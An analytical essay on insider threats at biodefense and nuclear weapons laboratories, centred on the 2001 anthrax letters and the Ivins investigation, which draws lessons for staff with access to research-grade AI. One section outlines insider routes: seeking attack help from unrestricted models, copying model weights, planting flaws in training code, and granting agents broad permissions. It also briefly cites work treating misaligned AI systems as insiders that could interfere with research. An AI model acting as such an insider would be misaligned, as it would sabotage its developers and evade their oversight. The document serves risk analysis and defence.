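# Insider threats in biodefense and nuclear weapons laboratories, and what they imply for staff with access to research-grade AI

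## Why laboratory insiders are compared with AI company staff

An insider is someone who uses authorised access to a site, material, system or information to cause harm. Locks, guards and passwords can help keep out burglars and hackers, but they do little against someone who already has access. Biodefense and nuclear weapons laboratories have faced an extreme version of this problem for decades. Biodefense laboratories keep dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments against them, and nuclear weapons laboratories design and maintain warheads. Both depend on people whom the authorities have checked and then trusted. Most of those people never abuse that trust, but a few have carried out attacks, spied, stolen, sabotaged or taken reckless risks.

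Staff at companies that develop advanced AI may now be in a position comparable to that of laboratory insiders. They can use powerful models before the public does, sometimes without the public version's safeguards. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued that the leading AI companies are "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than like pharmaceutical firms. If he is right, the laboratories' long experience might help estimate how often an AI company should expect a dangerous insider. Any such estimate depends on who counts as an insider, how a handful of cases is turned into a rate, and whether the two groups of people are really alike.

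### Four kinds of insider

Malicious insiders intend the harm they do. They include people who spy, steal or sabotage for a cause, for money or out of revenge. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws lessons for nuclear managers from insider cases in many fields, including the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Two of her Sikh bodyguards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her in October 1984, a few months after her government's assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials had proposed moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused, arguing that she could not claim to be secular and remove one community from her house.

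A reckless insider knowingly breaks rules or runs grave risks without intending the harm that may follow. Bunn and Sagan mention nuclear guards in the United States and Russia who switched off intrusion detectors because they were tired of checking false alarms. The guards knew what the detectors were for, but presumably did not want anyone to break in.

A coerced insider acts under threat. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault would open only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves took the families of two managers hostage and made the managers help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, alleging that he had taken part willingly and that his family's kidnapping was a sham, but he was acquitted. Insiders can be hard to classify because coercion and complicity can look the same from outside.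 Background checks cannot identify a loyal employee who will later be coerced, and monitoring does not stop people from protecting their families.

A careless insider makes a mistake or fails to pay attention without knowingly running a serious risk. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

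The hardest distinction to maintain is between reckless and careless insiders. CISA classes both as "unintentional" threats, and its "negligent" insiders are people who generally know the security policies but choose to ignore them. Its examples of negligence include losing a portable storage device and ignoring prompts to install software updates. Disabling an alarm at a nuclear site is far more serious, but it belongs in the same category under CISA's scheme. A reckless insider differs from a careless one in knowing that there is a grave risk, which is difficult to establish afterwards. While director of the CIA, John Deutch handled highly sensitive classified material on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Whether he was reckless or careless depends on what he understood at the time.

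*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), by Paul Martin of Coventry University and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute, rates insiders on two separate scales rather than sorting them into categories. One scale measures how deliberate their acts are, and the other measures how far an outsider directs or forces them. Two scales describe a bank manager who opens a vault to save his family better than a single scale from innocent to wicked, because he acts deliberately but entirely at someone else's command.

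The kinds of insider threat also call for different remedies, and measures that reduce mistakes or negligence would do little about a spy. According to the overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, better training and procedures may prevent honest mistakes, and employers may reduce negligence by getting workers more engaged in their jobs.

### Does an insider have to mean harm?

For some years, the main international guidance on nuclear insiders defined them as malicious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, published this definition in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008). The guidance defined an "adversary" as anyone performing or attempting a malicious act, and an "insider" as an adversary with authorised access to a nuclear facility, a transport operation or sensitive information. Read literally, this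 excludes an employee who causes a disaster without intending harm.

Bunn and Sagan objected that some of the most serious incidents were caused by people who had terrible judgment but no wish to kill. Their leading example is Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist. They think the best available evidence shows that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters mainly to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. They also cite milder cases, including Deutch's. The practical worry is that a security office that assumes insiders are traitors will screen for loyalty and for ties to terrorists or foreign governments, and will therefore clear a scientist who has no such ties but has a distorted idea of the public good.

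The objection is right about security practice but less decisive about the wording. Bunn and Sagan concede that errors as extreme as those they attribute to Ivins begin to fall under the IAEA's definition. The 2008 guide also lists coercion among an insider's possible motivations, so a person who commits a malicious act to save a relative already counted as an adversary. On that reading, an act can be malicious even if the person's motives are not, and mailing anthrax is malicious whatever the sender hoped to achieve. The definition's real gap is that it omits less extreme cases, such as people who switch off alarms or take secrets home for convenience.

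The 2020 revision of the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* changed the definition of an insider to anyone with authorised access who "could commit" criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, or make them easier for others. The term now covers the whole trusted workforce, most of whom will never do anything wrong. Within this group, the IAEA distinguishes the "insider adversary", who acts with awareness, intent and motivation, from the "unwitting insider", who is exploited by an adversary without realising it. Reckless people still fit neither category. A guard who disables a detector out of boredom meets the general definition because his act is intentional and unauthorised, but he has no malicious aim and nobody is exploiting him.

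US guidance has gone further in dropping malice as a requirement. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force, a federal body, wrote of insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". That breadth is useful to a manager who wants to prevent every sort of loss, but it is poorly suited to statistics. Bunn and Sagan quote a security expert's judgment that careless and complacent staff pose a larger threat than malicious ones. If that is right, any count that combines the two mostly measures carelessness. Estimating how often a trusted scientist becomes a killer or a spy requires counting malicious and reckless insiders separately and leaving out ordinary mistakes.

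### Turning cases into a rate

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined time, before anyone knows anything about a particular person. Suppose forty museums each give fifty employees a key to the storeroom and replace any keyholder who leaves, so that there are always 2,000 keyholders. Over ten years they accumulate 20,000 person-years, a person-year being one person holding access for one year. If four keyholders steal in that time, the base rate is 4 divided by 20,000, or one thief per 5,000 person-years.

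A new museum with 100 keyholders will accumulate 1,000 person-years in its first decade, so at the same rate the expected number of thieves is 0.2. If thefts occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The chance that a given keyholder steals in a given year is only 0.02 percent. A manager can therefore reasonably trust each employee and still plan for a theft.

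This estimate, however, depends on the new museum resembling the other forty. The group whose past rate is used for an estimate is called the reference class, and the choice of group can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose that ten of the forty museums never checked their stock, and that three of the four thieves worked in those ten. The rate there was 3 in 5,000 person-years, nine times the rate of 1 in 15,000 in the other thirty. The new museum's chance of having at least one thief in ten years is about 45 percent if it resembles the ten, and about 6 percent if it resembles the thirty. Calculation can't settle which group it resembles, so someone has to argue that the museums are alike in the ways that affect theft.

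A base rate of this kind has two other weaknesses. First, it counts only the four thieves who were caught, and the museums that never checked their stock are the most likely to have missed a fifth. Second, it depends on who is counted. Including twelve keyholders who propped the storeroom door open on hot afternoons would quadruple the rate, even though the number of thefts stayed the same.

### What access to research-grade AI allows

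Research-grade AI is a model that can do advanced scientific, software or security work and that people at its developer use before release or with fewer safeguards than the public version has. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls making a system available only to its developer "internal deployment". It expects companies to use their most capable systems internally for long periods before release, and in some cases never to release them. Its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) highlights the "privileged access" that individuals in the company have to such a system, and the system's use for valuable internal work such as automating AI research.

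An employee with this access could do harm in several ways, the simplest of which is to ask the model for help. Developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon, and often add filters that block such requests. Some staff need versions without these barriers, because a company cannot find out what a model could help a malicious user do if the model refuses to answer. A malicious employee could ask such a version for help with a real attack.

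The employee could also copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor it, and remove its safeguards. Arnold mainly fears that an employee will steal weights for a foreign intelligence service, which might recruit a willing employee or coerce an unwilling one. Stealing a vial or a kilogram of uranium leaves a shortfall that an inventory might reveal, but copying a file does not, because the original stays in place.

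A third possibility is that someone who can alter a model's training data or code plants a flaw that its users don't know about. The harm would then spread beyond the company to wherever the model is used.

In the last route, the insider means no harm. An AI agent is a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, and its operator decides what it is allowed to access. The AI developer Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that an agent with broad permissions to edit code, run experiments and communicate with researchers may have the opportunity to interfere with the research. An engineer who breaks company rules by granting such permissions to meet a deadline is comparable to the guard who switches off the detector.

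General guidance for employers addresses a different problem from staff access to unreleased AI models. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, and the new AI material covers using the technology to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

The insiders discussed here are people, but some authors now also apply the term to AI systems. These authors include Martin and Mercer; Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*; and Anthropic, in *Agentic Misalignment*.

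### The argument

The case for learning about AI companies from weapons and biodefense laboratories rests on three premises, the last of which draws on the first two:

1. Carefully screened elites with access to very dangerous things have produced insiders who did grave harm, though rarely.
2. AI company staff with access to research-grade AI resemble those elites in the relevant ways.
3. So one should expect grave insiders among AI staff at a similar rate per person-year, or at a higher one.

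Bunn and Sagan contrast diamond mines and casinos, which assume that their employees may steal, with intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations, which regard their staff as a carefully screened elite. Such organisations have good reasons to stress loyalty, but doing so can lead managers to believe that insider threats only happen elsewhere. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after they had joined, so there may have been nothing for screening to detect when they were hired. These sources don't show how common insider threats are. Bunn and Sagan call serious insider problems "relatively rare", but they chose their cases for the lessons in them and didn't count the people who had access and behaved well. Any estimate of the rate would need that count from another source.

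The second premise is the most open to challenge. Arnold's comparison covers what AI companies hold and who might want to steal it, but covers little about the people who work there, and the rate of insider threats depends on both. Access also differs in what it provides. A scientist in a biodefense laboratory may have a lethal pathogen within reach, whereas an AI employee who gets harmful advice from an unrestricted model still has to find materials and use them successfully. Most people who get the advice might get no further. These remaining steps protect against misuse of a model's answers but not against theft of its weights, which is complete once a copy leaves the company.

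Whether the third premise should read "similar" or "higher" depends largely on how well screening works. Arnold complains that AI companies still operate like commercial technology firms, and for the riskiest models he wants federal vetting, security clearances and continuous training of staff. If such measures keep many dangerous people out of the laboratories, a company without these measures should expect a higher rate than the laboratories had. If they catch few, as Bunn and Sagan's doubts about background checks suggest, the rate might be roughly the same. The mix of insiders may also differ, because espionage depends on a foreign buyer and coercion on someone willing to make threats, while recklessness requires only a deadline and an inconvenient rule.

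## The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades, and the FBI believed he had used spores from his own laboratory. No court tested the FBI's conclusion, because Ivins killed himself before prosecutors charged him.

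### Two mailings

The first letters were postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. They went to Tom Brokaw, the NBC news anchor, and to the *New York Post*. Another letter probably reached American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, but nobody ever found it. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The sender dated all four surviving letters "09-11-01" and ended them with "Allah is great", presumably to make readers blame Islamist terrorists.

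Twenty-two people caught anthrax, 11 by inhaling spores and 11 through the skin. Five of those who inhaled spores died: Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood postal facility in Washington; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old in Connecticut whose mail had probably picked up spores from other mail. These details come from the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the government's account of its case, which uses the FBI's name for the investigation.

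Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and seven of the 26 buildings tested on Capitol Hill. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Brentwood stayed shut for 26 months, and the centre in New Jersey that had processed the letters did not reopen until March 2005.

For about two weeks nobody realised an attack had taken place. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other common complaints. Suspicion arose only when two American Media employees happened to enter the same Florida hospital with pneumonia-like symptoms. The authorities announced on October 4 that Stevens had anthrax, and he died the next day. The sender then posted the letters to the senators between October 6 and 9.

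### The wrong insider

At first, investigators did not know whether they were looking for a government, a terrorist group or one person. A task force of FBI agents and postal inspectors did preliminary investigations of 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 of them in depth. It conducted over 10,000 interviews on six continents.

The bacteria gave the first useful lead. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists have found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. A sample from the cow went to USAMRIID, and by 2001 the strain had spread from there to other laboratories. The task force identified 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad that held it. The sender had therefore almost certainly got the strain from a laboratory, directly or through someone else, and suspicion fell on the staff of those laboratories.

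One of these was Steven Hatfill, a researcher at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999. In the first four months, eight people gave his name to the FBI. He had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon, and he had commissioned a study of an anthrax attack by post. He had also repeatedly obtained the antibiotic then approved for inhaled anthrax, including two days before each mailing. Agents searched his home and a pond near Frederick, Maryland, where they found a plastic container that someone might have used to fill the letters. By August 2002 the public knew he was under investigation.

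The Department of Justice later accepted that there were innocent explanations. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, people in biodefense commonly wrote attack scenarios for training, and nothing tied him to the container. Genetic evidence finally cleared him by pointing to a flask of spores that he had never been able to reach, but it was not complete until 2007, about five years after his name became public.

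According to the Department, the interest in Hatfill did not hold up other work, because the task force had about 30 investigators and kept following other leads. But Hatfill, who was innocent, spent years under public suspicion of five killings, while the scientist the FBI later blamed kept working at Fort Detrick.

The number of tips was also a poor guide. Eight people named Hatfill, while the Department describes one early warning about Ivins. A scientist who had known him in the 1970s told investigators in early 2002 that he had been obsessed with her for years, seemed unstable and worked with anthrax. Hatfill drew more attention because he talked so much about anthrax attacks, but people who work in biodefense have to think about such attacks. A security office that treats an interest in weapons as a warning sign will therefore suspect many innocent people.

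### From the spores to a flask

When technicians grew bacteria from the letters, a small share of the colonies looked different from the rest. Outside laboratories working for the FBI traced these differences to genetic mutations and developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the task force used subpoenas and searches to collect 1,070 samples of the Ames strain. The task force believed these represented every culture in the laboratories known to hold the strain. A sample with all four mutations would probably share a history with the spores in the letters.

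By early 2007 eight samples had tested positive for all four. Laboratory records traced the eight to a single batch of spores at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029. Ivins had made the batch in 1997 for vaccine tests, combining spores he had grown with spores supplied by another Army facility, and had looked after it ever since. The Department's theory was that someone had used material from the batch to grow the spores in the letters. It did not claim that the powder came straight from the batch.

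Investigators could now concentrate on people who had been able to take some of this batch. Fourteen people, including Ivins, had access to the high-containment rooms around the flask in September and October 2001. Investigators compared their movements and concluded that only Ivins had spent long periods there alone without a documented reason. If Ivins was responsible, the detection lag, the time between an insider's first harmful act and when that insider is identified, was between six and seven years.

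### The evidence apart from genetics

The most telling evidence against Ivins was the electronic record of who entered those rooms. His evening and weekend time there totaled less than nine hours from January to July 2001. It rose to about 11 hours in August and 31 in September, then fell to about 16 in October and six in November. He was there on each of the three nights before the first letters could have been posted, and on eight consecutive nights before the second mailing.

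When investigators confronted him, Ivins said he liked to go to the laboratory to escape a difficult home life. The Department of Justice answered that he had not kept such hours during other personal troubles, and that his emails from those weeks described his home life as improving. On five of the nights he had noted the health of mice in a colleague's study, but the Department thought this accounted for only a small part of the time. He had no alibi for the first mailing, and could account for only a few of the 69 hours in which the second might have taken place.

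Other evidence linked Ivins more loosely to the letters. The sender had used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, near premises of the sorority Kappa Kappa Gamma. By his own account, Ivins had been obsessed with the sorority since his student days. He had often driven for three hours or more just to look at one of its houses, and he had burgled two of them. He also had a habit of posting packages from distant towns under false names. Small printing flaws showed that the envelopes came from a batch sold at post offices in Maryland and Virginia. The closest matches had gone to several offices, including the one in Frederick, a few blocks from his home.

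Ivins was also helping with the investigation. As a leading expert on anthrax, he examined spores from the letters, and like other scientists he supplied samples for the FBI's collection. The Department considered some of his samples questionable. A few months after the attacks, he tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own work area, cleaned the area and did not report it. He later suggested that his two closest friends were the culprits. In the week after agents searched his home in November 2007, he threw out a book about codes and went outside at about one in the morning to check that the rubbish truck had taken it.

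In July 2008 Bruce Ivins told a therapy group that he was a suspect and had a plan to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him. The police took him to hospital the next day. The hospital released him two weeks later, after finding that he was not a danger to himself or others. He took an overdose within about two days and died on July 29. Prosecutors had been preparing to seek authorisation to ask a grand jury for an indictment.

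None of this places Ivins in Princeton on the dates of the mailings. Much of it is also the sort of thing investigators find when they examine someone's entire life, and they investigated over a thousand people. The task force eventually cleared, among others, a scientist with a possible financial motive who had travelled to New Jersey around the time of both mailings, and a microbiologist who had killed himself after the attacks. Ivins's threats in 2008 prove even less about 2001, because he made them after being told to expect the death penalty.

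The records of Bruce Ivins's laboratory hours are better evidence because machines made them at the time, before anyone had a reason to suspect him. Still, they implicate him in particular only if the spores came from his flask and preparing them took roughly as long as he was there.

### What the science could establish

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to examine the science behind the investigation. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the origin of the spores. The genetic results were consistent with descent from RMR-1029 but did not prove it.

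One of the committee's reasons was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The instructions to the laboratories were also too imprecise to ensure comparable samples. And the Department had overstated the evidence that one of Ivins's samples had not come from his flask, which it treated as a sign of guilt.

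The committee also saw no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, or whether the work took days or months. This weakens the argument based on Ivins's night hours, but it also weakens one made in his defence. *GAO Analysis Highlights Lab Samples Excluded in Sloppy FBI Anthrax Investigation*, a post on emptywheel, a blog that has long criticised the case, argued that he was very unlikely to have produced all the material alone. If the time and skill required are unknown, that claim is no better founded than the Department's confidence that he could have.

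The committee learned late in its work of a foreign site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some samples from the site had shown traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and no live anthrax grew from the samples. The committee wanted a more thorough review of this evidence. It took no view on whether Ivins was guilty, and it had no mandate to assess the police work.

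The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* lists the government's reply under February 15, 2011. According to Arab News, the FBI said in a written statement that science had provided leads but rarely solves a case alone, and that the investigation as a whole had determined the outcome. Alice Gast, the committee's chair, described the scientific evidence as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

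The reply is partly reasonable, since investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence. But a year earlier the Department had written that the genetic analysis "conclusively identified the murder weapon". The other evidence also depends on the genetics. Ivins's hours looked incriminating because the task force had already narrowed its search to people who had access to one flask. If that flask was only the probable source, some suspicion returns to people at the other 17 laboratories that held the strain.

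The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, looked more narrowly at the genetic tests. Its report *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI's four contractors had generally verified and validated the tests, but the FBI had set no common framework. Each contractor therefore developed its tests differently, and one skipped a step that shows whether a test is accurate and sensitive enough for its purpose. Nobody had calculated how confident one could be in the results. The GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion about Ivins, and the FBI agreed with the GAO's recommendations.

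The missing calculation matters because a match is strong evidence only if unrelated cultures rarely match. The FBI's collection gives a rough indication that such matches are rare, since only eight of 1,070 samples had all four mutations and all eight traced back to one batch. This indication is only as reliable as the sampling, which the GAO found the FBI had not controlled rigorously. The GAO also found that scientists still knew too little about how such mutations arise.

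### Who else could have taken the spores

Before it blamed Ivins, the FBI eliminated as many as 419 other people who might have had access to his flask or to spores he had shared, according to joint reporting by the news organisations ProPublica and McClatchy and the television program *Frontline*. The Department's account lists 131 people with access to the high-containment rooms in Ivins's building, 246 with access to similar rooms in a second building, and 42 who entered a commercial laboratory that had received some of the spores, which also adds up to 419. The Department notes that some people may appear in both of the first two groups, so the true number could be lower.

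The 419 also had very different opportunities. The count for the two Army buildings goes back to October 1997, when Ivins made the batch. In the weeks around the mailings, only 14 people could enter the rooms where he kept it. The Department added the second building as a precaution because an early record suggested that the flask had once been there. Small samples did go there for experiments and sometimes stayed overnight. At the commercial laboratory, staff worked in pairs or groups, and their hours on the days of the first mailing left no time to drive to Princeton.

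Two security reviews from 2002 cast some doubt on this process of elimination. A seven-member team from Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, conducted one, and auditors from the Army inspector general's office conducted the other. Neither was public until ProPublica and its partners obtained copies about nine years later. The reporters concluded from the reviews that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have left the building with a small amount of anthrax.

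The Sandia team found that Fort Detrick's personnel database omitted 213 USAMRIID employees and still included 80 people who had left. New staff could begin work with deadly germs before their background checks were complete. No rules covered moving specimens between buildings, and a tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in a second building. The Department's account describes overnight stays, but the two accounts may refer to different occasions.

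The Army auditors found that pathogens, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, had no set minimum level of protection. An Army regulation on hazardous biological substances had existed for 22 years, but two of the three laboratories at Fort Detrick were unaware of it, and the third ignored it as outdated. Contractors' laboratories did not have to screen people who worked with anthrax.

Better inventories might not have helped much. The Sandia team pointed out that someone could remove a little of a pathogen without leaving a detectable shortfall, because germs multiply. Copying a computer file leaves no shortfall either, whereas removing uranium reduces the stock.

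The Department replied that the FBI had looked at everyone with card access to the high-containment rooms and then investigated "all individuals with theoretical access" to the spores. This partly answers the criticism, because investigators relied on door records, notebooks and vaccination lists rather than on the faulty staff rosters. But the door records began only in August 1998, ten months after Ivins made the batch. Investigators also found 14 occasions before the attacks on which someone had taken spores from the batch without an entry in Ivins's log. They followed up each one, but they would have missed any unlogged withdrawal that left no trace elsewhere.

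Most of these doubts are about which insider sent the letters, and few suggest that the sender had no connection with a laboratory. If Ivins was innocent, the most likely sender is still someone with authorised access to the Ames strain, or an outsider who obtained it from such a person. There are other possibilities. The Sandia team cited a study that found 11 cases in which terrorists or other non-state groups acquired biological agents from legitimate collections, and the traces at the foreign site remain unexplained. Even so, it's safer to count this case as one insider attack than to name the attacker, which matters when estimating the rate of such attacks.

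### What people knew about Ivins

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), he also wanted lessons that might help prevent future attacks. The panel published a redacted 285-page report in March 2011.

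The panel's main findings are available in *Mar. 25* (Lake, 2012), a post on a blog about the case. When Ivins began work at USAMRIID in 1980, he already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness, which the panel thought would have disqualified him from a "Secret" security clearance if officials had known about it. Ivins left important facts out of his statements, but background investigators also ignored inconsistencies, did not interview him to resolve them and did not ask for his available medical records. For example, CBS News reported that Ivins had named on his forms a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the Army hired him, yet no investigator spoke to her or read her records.

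Ivins had signed several waivers, so the panel did not blame privacy law, though his doctors may have believed that the law prevented them from speaking. Several clinicians who treated him before 2001 did not know he had a clearance and would have advised against it. But his psychiatrist from 2000 to 2008 still thought he should have full access to anthrax, even after recommending that a hospital hold him against his will as a danger to himself and others. An employer who only asked this psychiatrist whether Ivins was fit for the work would have been reassured.

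It's also unclear whether refusing him a clearance would have kept him away from anthrax, as the panel claimed it would. David Franz, who commanded USAMRIID in the 1990s, said in an interview carried by the radio station WUWF (2008) that most of the scientists had Secret clearances mainly so that they could read classified documents. They did not then need clearances to work with the pathogens. If so, checking Ivins's records properly might have ended his access to classified documents but left him in the laboratory.

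Some colleagues had seen signs of trouble too. In emails that the Department of Justice later published, Ivins told a former colleague in 2000 that he had "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times". In October 2001 another colleague described him to her as "an absolute manic basket case". One co-worker remembered him weeping at his desk, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Despite his demons, Ivins remained in high-security lab*. Friends who received alarming emails did not have his psychiatric records, and most of his therapists did not know about his clearance. The laboratory was in the best position to combine this information, but the panel found that failures of supervision and communication had let him avoid scrutiny before and after the attacks.

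Ivins remained at work after he became the main suspect. His clearance allowed him into the most dangerous laboratories until July 10, 2008, according to the ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect*, which drew on *Washington Post* reporting. A Pentagon spokesman, Geoff Morrell, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Delving into the suspect's state of mind* that withdrawing a suspect's clearance would probably endanger the investigation, and that the Defense Department took discreet precautions instead. Any employer faces this dilemma, since removing a suspect's access also warns them. But that is a weak justification for leaving his access in place during the last eight months, because agents had searched Ivins's home in November 2007, knowing that this would confirm to him that he was under investigation.

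### Objections to the panel

The panel described missed records and also concluded that Ivins had sent the letters, citing his psychological disposition, behavioural history, motive and means.

Annette Hanson, a forensic psychiatrist, objected to this in The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*. No court had found Ivins guilty, and she thought the panel had presented an inference about his psychology as established fact. Most American jurisdictions do not admit psychological profiles as evidence of guilt, and there have been too few bioterrorists to support a reliable profile of one. She also criticised the sale of the report, which contained his medical history, by a non-profit organisation whose president, Gregory Saathoff, had chaired the panel. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) partly answers her by stating that the panel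 did not try to apply or derive a bioterrorist profile, and that no member believed one exists. But Hanson objected mainly to inferring guilt from Ivins's character, which does not require a general profile.

Others doubted the panel's independence. Saathoff, a longtime FBI consultant, had reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records after the suicide and then proposed the panel himself. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that the FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses for the nine unpaid members. Saathoff said that no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before it was complete. Richard Rowley, a critic who argued with Lake in the comments on his blog, replied that the panel could not count as an outside body because Saathoff had been the task force's main forensic psychiatrist. Lake answered that the panel's subject was the failures at USAMRIID,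 and that the members Saathoff had proposed had no previous involvement in the case.

According to emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), Representatives Rush Holt and Jerrold Nadler tried to obtain a broader, independent review of the case in 2009 and 2010, and President Obama threatened a veto to prevent Congress from requiring one.

Saathoff's ties to the FBI are a good reason to discount the panel's verdict on Ivins's guilt, which supported the FBI's conclusion. They matter less for the panel's findings about missed records, because whether anyone contacted the psychiatrist named on a form is a factual question, and the answer embarrassed the government.

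A more serious problem with using those findings to design a screening program is that the panel studied one man, whom it believed to be a murderer, and looked back for warning signs. It didn't examine how many other scientists at USAMRIID had comparable psychiatric histories and never hurt anyone. Without that number, nobody can tell how well such a history predicts an attack. Even so, the Army has since introduced regular mental-health screening for staff who work with these pathogens.

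### Malicious or reckless?

The Department of Justice stressed Ivins's fear for his work more than any other motive. By the summer of 2001 the military's anthrax vaccine was failing its potency tests, and USAMRIID was down to its last approved lot. Managers were considering moving resources to other research and transferring Ivins to work on a different disease. One of them recalled that he protested that he was an anthrax researcher. Critics were also blaming the vaccine for the unexplained illnesses of Gulf War veterans. Within months of the attacks the regulator had approved the vaccine, and Ivins's program had revived.

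This would explain why a vaccine scientist might want the public to fear anthrax, but others also stood to gain. The task force had investigated the vaccine's manufacturer, its employees and its shareholders for that reason.

The panel put more emphasis on revenge and a desire for personal and professional validation, according to The Washington Times (2011). Saathoff said Ivins wanted revenge on "a number of entities". The Department named a journalist, a scientist and a lawyer whom Ivins resented for criticizing the vaccine or demanding information about it, but none of the known letters went to them.

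If revenge was the motive, Ivins was plainly a malicious insider. He is harder to classify if the motive was the vaccine, because reviving interest in anthrax required a scare but not necessarily deaths. The sender told the first recipients to take penicillin, which fits a wish to frighten people without killing them. He may have expected everyone to get treatment in time. That would make him reckless about the deaths, which is close to how Bunn and Sagan see him.

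The second mailing is strong evidence against this view. By the time those letters were mailed, the country knew that a man in Florida had anthrax, and he had already died. An anthrax specialist who mailed more spores then could not have believed that a warning in the envelope would keep people safe. The sender also told the recipients this time that they would die, and left out the advice to take penicillin.

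If Ivins sent the letters, he counts as a malicious insider, because even the first letters were meant to terrify the people who opened them, and terror is itself a harm.

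## Other insiders in biological laboratories

Other insiders in biological laboratories have done far less damage than the person who sent the anthrax letters, and most acted for different reasons. Some of the cases below were apparently attacks on co-workers. Another case began when a professor reported plague bacteria missing, and ended with convictions mostly for financial fraud. In Canada, two scientists allegedly worked in secret with the Chinese military.

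### Attacks on co-workers

In the autumn of 1996 someone left muffins and doughnuts in a laboratory break room at a large medical centre in Texas. Twelve laboratory workers who ate them fell severely ill between October 29 and November 1. Kolavic, Kimura and colleagues (1997), in *Outbreak of Shigella dysenteriae Type 2 Among Laboratory Workers*, attributed the outbreak to deliberate contamination with a bacterium that causes dysentery.

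*1997 Outbreak of Shigella dysenteriae Infections Due to Intentional Poisoning, Texas*, an Outbreak Database online summary that misdates the 1996 event, reports that stool samples from eight people contained an identical strain. The strain matched bacteria from a partially eaten muffin and likely came from the laboratory's own stock. An outsider would have needed access to both the stock and the break room, so the poisoner was very probably an insider. As with the anthrax letters, comparing bacteria could narrow the search to a laboratory but could not identify which person there was responsible.

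A case from Japan involved a similar motive. W. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998) describes Mitsuru Suzuki, a physician who was angry about his treatment during his medical training and allegedly infected other health workers and patients. Carus adds that Suzuki may also have been creating cases for his research into the typhoid bacterium. If so, his motives were mixed, as Bruce Ivins's may have been.

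The most recent case took place at the Integrated Research Facility, which is at Fort Detrick but is separate from the institution where Ivins worked. The facility belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and studies diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. NIH stopped all experimental work there on April 29, 2025. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that a contractor had risked an outbreak over a "personal dispute", according to The Blaze, a conservative news site. The same article cites an official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, who told Fox News that the contractor poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab* reports that the official also said the person responsible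 had since been fired.

NIH's formal explanation was vaguer. A spokesman, Bradley Moss, told *Wired*, in a statement that Gizmodo reported, that the cause was "personnel issues involving contract staff that compromised the facility's safety culture". NIH also put the facility's director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave. Gizmodo was somewhat sceptical of the explanation because HHS was going through a disorderly restructuring. The unnamed official blamed the previous administration for the laboratory's poor safety culture, which suggests that the department had a political interest in how the story was told.

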